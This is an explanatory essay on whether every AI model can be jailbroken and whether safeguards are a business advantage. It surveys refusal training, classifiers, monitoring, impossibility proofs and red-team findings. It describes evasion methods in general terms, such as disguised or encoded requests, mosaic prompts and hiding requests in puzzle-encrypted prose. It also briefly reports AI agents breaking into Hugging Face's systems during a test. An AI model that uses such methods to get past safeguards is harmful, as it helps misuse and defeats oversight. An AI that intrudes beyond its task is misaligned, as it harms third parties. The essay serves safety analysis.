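# Whether every AI model can be made to assist harm, and whether safeguards give a developer a competitive advantage

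## What is claimed, and how safeguards work

Developers of large AI models try to stop people from using the models to do harm, such as writing malicious software or building a biological weapon. The measures they take are called safeguards, and they range from how a model is trained to limits on who may use it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, acknowledged that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks (*Redeploying Fable 5*, a post about its newest model at the time).

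Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, judged the company's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Three days later, a government order prompted by one reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the company suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider". That wording leaves more room for a better method later than "probably impossible" would, though both are hedged judgements rather than proofs. Anthropic also had a motive for stressing the point that week, since a single jailbreak is poor grounds for withdrawing a model if every model has some, but the system card had made a similar point before the dispute began.

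In the same statement, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it. Even if someone will break the model anyway, the value of those safeguards to a buyer depends on their robustness, meaning how much effort, skill or money it takes to get past them. Robustness is a matter of degree, so one supplier's model can be more robust than a rival's without being unbreakable.

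### One request and the layers around a model

A user might ask Fable 5 for ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. The request goes to computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, where several separate mechanisms can stop it.

One of them is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. They give the model examples of proper refusals to imitate, then reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A plain request will usually fail at this point. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models for the non-profit FAR.AI, found that every model refused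 almost all test requests about chemical weapons and explosives when they were made without a jailbreak.

The training changes how a model responds but leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a differently worded request may still bring them out. Kumari's *Explained* lists some common ways to disguise a forbidden request, such as role-play, coded or misspelled language, and a series of innocent questions that gradually leads to it. The model sees only the conversation, so it cannot check whether someone who claims to be a security tester is one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol declines 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while Astra declines 91.5%, which still lets through about one in twelve.

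For that reason developers add safety classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that block what they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway. A disguised request that gets past the input classifier may still be blocked at the output, because working ransomware is recognisable however the user asked for it. Some classifiers check the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of the text. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice, and Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

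Most security work is dual use, which means that the same activity serves attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore trains its classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing code that exploits a flaw, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. A tester hired to break into a company's network and a criminal who wants to do the same may type identical words, and the text does not show which of them is authorised. To address this, Anthropic uses a "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. On how often ordinary users are affected, Fortune (2026) reported the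 company's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's own answers.

Classifiers have gaps as well. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier if they break a task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. Using several layers also makes it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. A prompt can defeat the refusal training without getting past the classifiers, so it is hard to judge such a claim without knowing which layer failed.

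Account monitoring is meant to catch users who, for example, ask for ransomware one function at a time. Developers keep logs and search them afterwards for patterns that aren't visible in any single exchange. Staff can review what the software flags, and the developer can end the user's session or, in severe cases, go to the police. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk and monitors more of their context. But monitoring mostly works after the fact, when the user may already have the answer, and it depends on storing what customers write. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, a policy it says "carries real costs for us with customers".

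Finally, developers can restrict who has access to a model. Mythos 5 has the same trained parameters as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations that defend important software. To get access, an extortionist would have to pass for one of them. Vetting establishes who a customer is, but not what they will later ask the model to do. It is also hard to extend to the general public. When the June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

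Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth". As a hypothetical example, if refusal training, classifiers and monitoring each missed one attempt in ten, and the misses were independent, one attempt in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a disguised request that misleads the model is more likely than average to mislead a classifier trained on similar text. The true figure would then be between one in a thousand and one in ten, and finding it would require testing the whole system.

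All this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The downloaded file retains the effects of refusal training and of anything the developer left out of the training data, but it doesn't include the classifiers, logs or customer checks, which are separate systems on the developer's side. A business that installs the model can add its own classifiers, but a ransomware gang has no reason to. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the refusal training, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to draft harmful requests for their tests. Honest users also depend on the safeguards trained into the model. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety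 Gaps Between AI Models* that a business hosting such a model itself will want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a user seeks harm and the model assists. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, which OpenAI treats as a separate pathway with separate safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents did such harm when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. A filter for malicious requests is little help when no user has made one. Progress on one problem also does not guarantee progress on the other. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than its earlier Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. Another problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions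 in a document or web page that the model processes for an innocent user. Published safety rankings often cover all of these problems, so a high rank does not necessarily mean strong resistance to jailbreaks.

### What "every model can be jailbroken" may mean

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic adds a third kind, the minor jailbreak, which only unblocks requests within the safety margin, so the output is probably harmless.

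Testers define "universal" differently, so two teams that both report a very broad jailbreak can mean different things. Timm and colleagues call a technique universal when its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it gets answered, exceeds 75% in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The Frontier Model Forum published a draft rating scale for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. The scale's top score for scope requires a technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

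A jailbreak can also work broadly and pose little danger. The Forum's scale, like an earlier draft from Anthropic, weighs uplift heavily, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what other available tools allow. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw when no other tool could find it would have been severe. The same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Such judgements cause friction between testers and developers. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, in his experience, developers listen to outside findings but dispute how serious they are.

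The claim that every AI model can be jailbroken may mean any of three things. The weakest is that for each model, some prompt exists that would jailbreak it. No one can settle this by trying prompts, because there are too many to try. Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million valid combinations of 67 known techniques. Support for this version has to come from mathematical argument, and it could be true of a model that nobody ever manages to break.

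A stronger claim is that a skilled team can find a jailbreak for every model it tests. The evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers are authorised to attack a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. Whether that evidence supports the claim depends on the kind of jailbreak. OpenAI reports that automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company then used to strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June 2026 and classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported to it as minor.

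The strongest claim is that anyone can make any AI model assist harm with little skill, time or money. Establishing this requires evidence of how much of each ordinary attackers would need, not just proof that experts succeed.

The claims differ in what they imply about the lowest cost of finding a jailbreak for a given model. The existence claim implies only that this cost is finite. The claim about skilled teams implies that it is below a professional budget, and the claim about anyone implies that it is below what an amateur would spend. All three allow the cost to differ between models. FAR.AI's announcement of its results, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports a cost of roughly $58 to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model and more than $14,200 for two others, although the tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.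 A developer would have little robustness to sell only if the cost were trivially small for every model, because the differences would then hardly matter to an attacker.

### Differentiator, moat and cost

Safeguards may also benefit the company that builds them in some ways but not in others. A company might win a bank's contract because of a classifier, lose a security firm's contract because of the same classifier, and see a rival adopt it within a year.

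A differentiator is a feature that leads customers to choose one supplier over another. The best evidence that safeguards are a differentiator would be customers who switched suppliers, paid more or wrote safeguards into their contracts, ideally when the competing models were otherwise about equally good. Surveys are weaker evidence, since few buyers will say they do not care about safety. Customers also need a way to compare models. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 and named businesses among its intended users. The launch suggests the company expects interest in such comparisons, but it does not show that anyone has changed supplier because of one.

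A moat is a business advantage that rivals cannot readily copy. A developer has one only if its lead lasts after competitors have tried to close it. Timm and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a lead in safeguards would last. They conclude that the weaker developers could close the gaps the team found with publicly described methods that others already use. But a known method can still be laborious to carry out. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. If a moat exists, it probably comes from that kind of effort more than from secret techniques.

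The claim that safeguards are a burden means that they make a model slower, more expensive or less useful, or delay its sale. Measures of this burden include harmless requests blocked, extra computing power used, weeks of delay and customers lost. Developers concede parts of the claim. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable 5's safeguards too broad. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, then warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company has little reason to invent such drawbacks in its own product, so these admissions deserve some trust, but they don't quantify the losses.

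## What the mathematical arguments prove

Trying prompts cannot settle whether every model has a successful jailbreak, so several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that one always exists, using general properties of language models and filters. Knowing roughly why refusal training fails in practice makes their proofs easier to judge.

### Why refusal training gives way

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, explained how "competing objectives" can lead a model to assist harm, and later work still uses their explanation. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict, for instance by prescribing a form of answer in which a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. If the other aims outweigh refusal, the model answers. To test this explanation,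 the researchers replaced the decisive phrase in one of their prompts with a neutral greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

Their other explanation is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but developers teach it to refuse with far fewer examples. The model can therefore handle kinds of input that the refusal examples never covered, such as text in an unusual encoding. When a harmful request arrives in one of these forms, the model understands it and answers as if it had never learned to refuse.

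Attacks built on these ideas succeeded on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues adapted from the developers' own red-teaming, and on more than 96% of all the requests they tested. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, and the models they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3) have long since been replaced. The success rates are out of date, but the explanation of why the attacks work has held up better, because a larger model still has conflicting aims and its abilities may outgrow its refusal training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence of this mismatch between abilities and refusal training, from attacks that combine techniques a model resists one at a time.

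Researchers have since looked for the same weakness inside the models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of open-weight models and scored each parameter by how much it contributed to those answers. They excluded parameters that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks.

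The parameters that supported malware requests also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm. But the altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers, so producing harmful answers and recognising harm seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. This helps explain how a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

This suggests that developers could weaken a model's ability to produce harmful answers instead of adding more refusals. But Orgad and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge had survived. The altered models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. The main experiments used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest commercial models.

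A refusal can also hide how close a model came to answering. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. Safety tests usually record only the text the model produces. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, also measured what it could have produced instead. Their method follows at most the two most likely tokens at each step for eight steps, giving up to 256 possible openings of an answer. Another language model labels each opening as harmful or safe, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

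Kapoor and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. When the models always chose the likeliest token, all four had an attack success rate of 0%, but they still assigned some probability to a harmful opening. This hidden probability was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The order changed when the team rewrote the requests with 18 known jailbreak templates. With the template that gave the highest probability for each request, the result was about 0.91 for both Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. A low hidden probability on plain requests therefore does not guarantee robustness under attack.

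The measure predicts real failures to some extent. For 30 of the requests, the team sampled 100 full answers with each template. Request-template pairs with a higher hidden probability tended to produce harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement). However, eight tokens cover little more than the start of an answer, and the method needs access to token probabilities. The models also ran without classifiers, so the figures describe refusal training alone.

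### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

If refusal training leaves harmful behaviour possible but rare, can a prompt always make it common? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that it can, under certain assumptions. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

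P₋ is the badly behaved source, and α is its share of the mixture before anyone enters a prompt. Good refusal training makes α very small, but the theorem holds for any α above zero, provided that P₋ behaves badly whatever the prompt and the two sources remain distinguishable. They are distinguishable if text from P₋ continues to look more typical of P₋ than of P₊, however long it runs.

The proof resembles an inference about which source wrote the prompt. Suppose a prompt consists of sentences that P₋ is likely to produce and P₊ is not. Each sentence is evidence for the badly behaved source, P₋, so the model's continuation draws more heavily on it. On average, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β, where β measures how distinguishable the sources are. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of sentences and eventually favour P₋, however small the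 starting value of α.

Wolf and colleagues also calculate a sufficient length for the prompt, in sentences:

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad source's score. With β = 5, at the low end of their estimates for Llama models, ε = 0.1 and α at one in a million, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If better training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, reducing α to one in a billion, the formula gives 4.9, so the attacker needs five sentences instead of four.

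Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A fixed instruction from the developer at the start of the conversation raises the bound in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's refusals during a conversation become part of the text it continues, so the attacker has to outweigh them. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, the model switched to the unwanted behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to the prediction.

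The experiment, however, measured agreeableness, which is very different from assistance with weapons or malware. It also took its prompts from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained to behave badly. An outsider attacking a commercial model has no such copy and would have to find a substitute. The theorem proves that a short prompt exists, but finding one may still take a long search.

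Two assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the algebra. The first is that the mixture still contains the bad behaviour. If a developer removed it altogether, for example by keeping the necessary knowledge out of the training data, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The second is that the sources stay distinguishable. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in a model with refusal training than in one without, and they conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. Orgad and colleagues found that the parameters behind harmful answers were easier to separate in models with safety training, which fits this conjecture, although separable parameters are not the same as distinguishable text.

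The proof also covers only the model itself, with no classifiers around it. The prompts it constructs consist of text typical of bad behaviour, which is what an input classifier is designed to detect.

### The limits of filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether a filter outside the model could close the gap. One of their arguments starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. "Acts as ransomware" is such a property, so no filter can correctly classify every program as ransomware or not. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length, but they point to antivirus software as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice.

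The main result holds for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its answer if the user asks, and that an encrypted harmful answer counts as harmful whenever the recipient can decrypt it. If a filter allows some outputs and forbids others, then for any allowed output, some transformation would turn a forbidden output into it. The filter cannot determine whether the user holds the key, so the allowed output might be an encrypted harmful answer. To guarantee that it stops every harmful answer, the filter would have to forbid that output too, and the same reasoning applies to every other output. The only consistent rules are therefore to forbid everything or to allow everything.

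That standard is demanding because it forbids an output merely because a key might exist. A filter that also reads the user's request could notice an instruction to encrypt the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not cover such a filter, but they argue that judging complicated instructions leads back to the problem posed by Rice's theorem.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. No filter that judges one exchange at a time can rule this out. However, the user must know how the pieces fit together, and the smaller the pieces, the more the user must already know. At the extreme, a model that supplies only letters of the alphabet does not help a user who needs the finished text to arrange them. Mosaic prompts are most worrying when the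 pieces are hard to make and easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, and should control access and monitor users where filters alone cannot give guarantees.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from November, shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given text. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do certain things when run does not. Any filter that catches every output forbidden by the second kind of policy must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

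The infinitely many blocked outputs could all be texts that no user would ever want, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. If output length is limited, a perfect filter exists in principle, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list. That list could be astronomically long, so the practical question is how much computing a good filter needs.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to address that question. Its main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Developers have good reason to use such filters, because a filter as large as the model would make every answer much more expensive. The proof exploits the difference in computing power between the filter and the model with a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to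 set but takes a known number of sequential steps to solve, so that extra computers do not help.

An attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found by solving a puzzle. The encrypted request looks like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random digits to choose among plausible next words, and the attacker gives it the encrypted request instead. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model has time to recover the digits from the word choices, solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request. A filter that runs faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This conclusion depends on the standard but unproven assumption that such puzzles have no shortcut.

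The proof shows that such filters cannot protect some models, but it does not show that the models on sale are among them. The model in the proof has to look for a hidden puzzle in ordinary prose and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but argue that security flaws have looked contrived before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This argument is a fair warning against overconfidence but weak evidence about any particular model.

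A companion theorem covers output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This works because harm, in their set-up, depends on consequences that neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They agree that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the output, so the theorem is more troubling for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee than for instructions to build a bomb.

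Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. Their argument assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it does not cover classifiers that check a model's activations. Experiments are needed to find out how well those classifiers work, and the same is true of refusal training.

### Whether one successful prompt makes safeguards worthless

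None of these theorems covers a complete commercial system. Wolf and colleagues leave out filters, Ball and colleagues leave out filters with access to the model's internals, and the mosaic argument doesn't cover monitoring that connects one conversation with the next. It is reasonable to infer from the proofs and the long record of successful attacks that some jailbreak exists for every such system, but the theorems don't prove it. Anthropic's "probably impossible" is about as strong a statement as the mathematics supports.

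Even if the inference is right, safeguards could still be useful. Their value depends on how much effort or money an attack takes, how likely the attacker is to be caught and how much the answer helps the attacker. The proofs do not address these factors.

An invented example shows how much the first two can matter. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer, and each attempt's outcome is independent of the others. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An attacker who can retry freely therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

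If each failure also carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on any attempt and a 0.999% chance of failing and losing the account. Otherwise the attacker tries again with the same odds. The chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.999), or about 9%. This is about one-seventh of the earlier chance of success with one account, although the safeguard is just as likely to stop each attempt.

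The attacker can open more accounts. An account lasts about 91 attempts on average, so with eleven accounts the chance of at least one success is back up to 65%. The ban therefore adds the price of an account to every 91 or so attempts. That price is close to zero if an account requires only a new email address, but it may be more than most attackers can pay if an account requires a verified identity or an approved organisation.

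A rival's system might let through 0.01% of attempts instead of 0.1%. Some prompt still succeeds against it, so the existence claim is true of both systems. But 1,000 attempts with no risk of a ban would now produce a success only 9.5% of the time. With the same risk of a ban as before, one account would succeed about 1% of the time, and an attacker would need around 100 accounts to reach the earlier 63%. A buyer who cares about misuse has reason to prefer the rival's system if someone can measure the difference.

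Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the example suggests, while one who repeats the same failing prompt may never succeed. The example also stops at the first success, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or pass it to others without another search. A low success rate per attempt is then less reassuring, and the developer has to notice and block the technique quickly. Only red-teaming can establish how much effort it takes to jailbreak real systems.

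The proofs also do not account for uplift. They concern whether an attacker can obtain any output from a forbidden set, so an answer that repeats a public web page counts the same as one that solves a problem the attacker could not have solved alone.

A model that refuses every request is completely safe but useless. Ball and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring their filter to accept innocent prompts, while Glukhov and colleagues count it as one of the two consistent rules. As a middle course, a developer could allow only requests and answers from a list approved in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues note that the model would then amount to a large lookup table. The filter results rule out combining complete safety with full usefulness, but a developer can still trade some of one for more of the other, as Anthropic did with the wider safety margin for Fable 5.

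This also limits what a supplier can honestly promise. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system never produces X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. They add that other parts of a system can sometimes enforce a rule exactly. For example, software that checks every action an AI agent attempts, and can stop any of them, can reliably block a fixed list of actions, such as deleting files, even though no filter could predict from the agent's code whether it would attempt them.

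## What expert red teams have found

Much of the public evidence from red-teaming commercial systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation set up in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

### Who tests, and what counts as success

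AISI's red team poses as attackers and tries to extract answers that a developer's policy forbids. Developers take part voluntarily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work, Davies says the team has spent two years testing with most of the leading developers. It worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, its system of safety classifiers. In both cases the team reported the attacks it found and helped to fix the weaknesses. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft that also includes safeguard testing.

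The team needs more than a single harmful answer to claim success. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a "recipe" for getting accurate harmful information consistently, over the many exchanges a real project would need. AISI reports that its jailbreaks produce forbidden information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. This standard is much stricter than that of Wei and colleagues, who also counted inaccurate answers. However, the comparison AISI describes in most detail used only requests about biological misuse, so a jailbreak could count as "universal" there without working on any other subject.

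By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That total includes tests of what models can do, so the red team may have attacked fewer of them. Still, the team found a jailbreak for every model it attacked, which is strong evidence that a skilled team can do so for every model it tests. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because few have this team's experience and none has the developers' cooperation.

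### OpenAI's models in 2026

In spring 2026, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including tasks the model carries out over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Developing the jailbreak took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

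GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported technique, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August with the same set of safeguards, so AISI's expectation presumably applies to that version too.

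Long tasks matter because OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need much more effort and the model would perform worse. A universal jailbreak avoids both problems, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about techniques that unblock a single task.

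OpenAI gave AISI information that criminals do not get: the exact wording of the policies, the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors answers, and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary customer whose request fails has to guess which layer stopped it and why. AISI's experts would probably have needed longer without this information, so "within hours" is a poor estimate of the effort an outsider faces. Outsiders, however, can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. OpenAI gave similar access to four private red-teaming organisations, which tested for more than a month, and it reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. Giving testers this access is a sensible way to find weaknesses early.

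A search that finds no weaknesses is even harder to interpret. In the same month that OpenAI published AISI's successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the model had withstood FAR.AI's tests. Both results can be correct, because AISI had inside information, FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and OpenAI had repaired some weaknesses between the two sets of tests.

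A failed search for jailbreaks can be weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a team finds jailbreaks for a hypothetical system at a steady average rate of one every 40 hours. It would still find none in about 78% of ten-hour searches (e^(−10/40)). The absence of a known universal jailbreak for Fable 5 calls for the same caution, because its strength as evidence depends on how long and how well people had looked.

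There is less independent evidence for OpenAI's newer models. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing both internal and external testing. AISI also tested Astra, for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but with the cyber safeguards switched off. Those tests measured whether the model could break into a realistic company network, not how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks.

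### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI compared two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields, and they worked about equally well once found. The expert used an already public weakness against the earlier model but needed a new technique for the later one.

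AISI compared only two models and does not name them, so some of this gap may reflect a difference between developers and not six months of progress in safeguards. That difference can be large. Davies reports that among the latest models from different providers, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI's report is meant to illustrate trends and not to compare particular developers, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. But buyers cannot use the figures to choose a supplier, and outside researchers cannot check them.

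Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The hours do not include the years the testers spent learning their trade, or the earlier attacks they can draw on. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also warns that this comparison measured how often the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them.

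At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert labour costs $1,400, which many criminal groups could afford if they could find someone with the skill. This supports the claim that a professional budget is enough to jailbreak even a well-defended model.

How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend as much on the kind of request as on the model. Davies says one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI offers two reasons for such gaps. Developers design some safeguards, such as an extra monitoring model, for a single category of harm, so these safeguards don't protect against others. A field with few harmless uses is also easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without getting in the way of honest customers.

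OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set, compared with 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The two sets contain different examples, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect a lower rate for cybersecurity because so much security work is dual use. Coverage can be patchy even within one field. AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

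Davies thinks this unevenness explains why public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A developer publishes results showing strong resistance, and within days someone posts a screenshot of the same model producing something offensive. Both may be accurate, because the developer focused on a narrow set of dangerous requests and the screenshot shows a response to a different kind. For a customer, then, a supplier's robustness in one field is a poor guide to its robustness in another. Robustness also depends on how the supplier offers its model, and AISI has seen much less progress in protecting open-weight models.

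### Whether more capable models resist better

When Davies began this work, some people expected the problem to shrink as models improved, because a more intelligent model might understand a situation well enough to recognize a trick. AISI looked for this effect in data from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, in which participants attacked AI models in many situations. The researchers chose a set of attacks from the competition that covered several kinds of malicious request, and compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often the attacks succeeded against it.

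The relationship between capability and robustness was weak. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies adds that the trend was slightly positive, so more capable models tended to be a little more robust, but nothing in the data resembled the 40-fold gap between the two models in the timing comparison.

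AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to misuse if its monitoring model does not improve with it, because an attacker can then use a language or code that only the main model understands. This is a practical version of the gap between model and filter in Ball and colleagues' proof.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. The R² figure alone doesn't establish this, because it suggests that capability is not the main cause but doesn't identify what is. GPQA, which Davies calls flawed, is also only one measure of capability. If the models in the competition had similar GPQA scores, a real effect of capability would have been hard to detect. Success rates for a fixed set of attacks also don't measure how long an expert needs to invent a new one.

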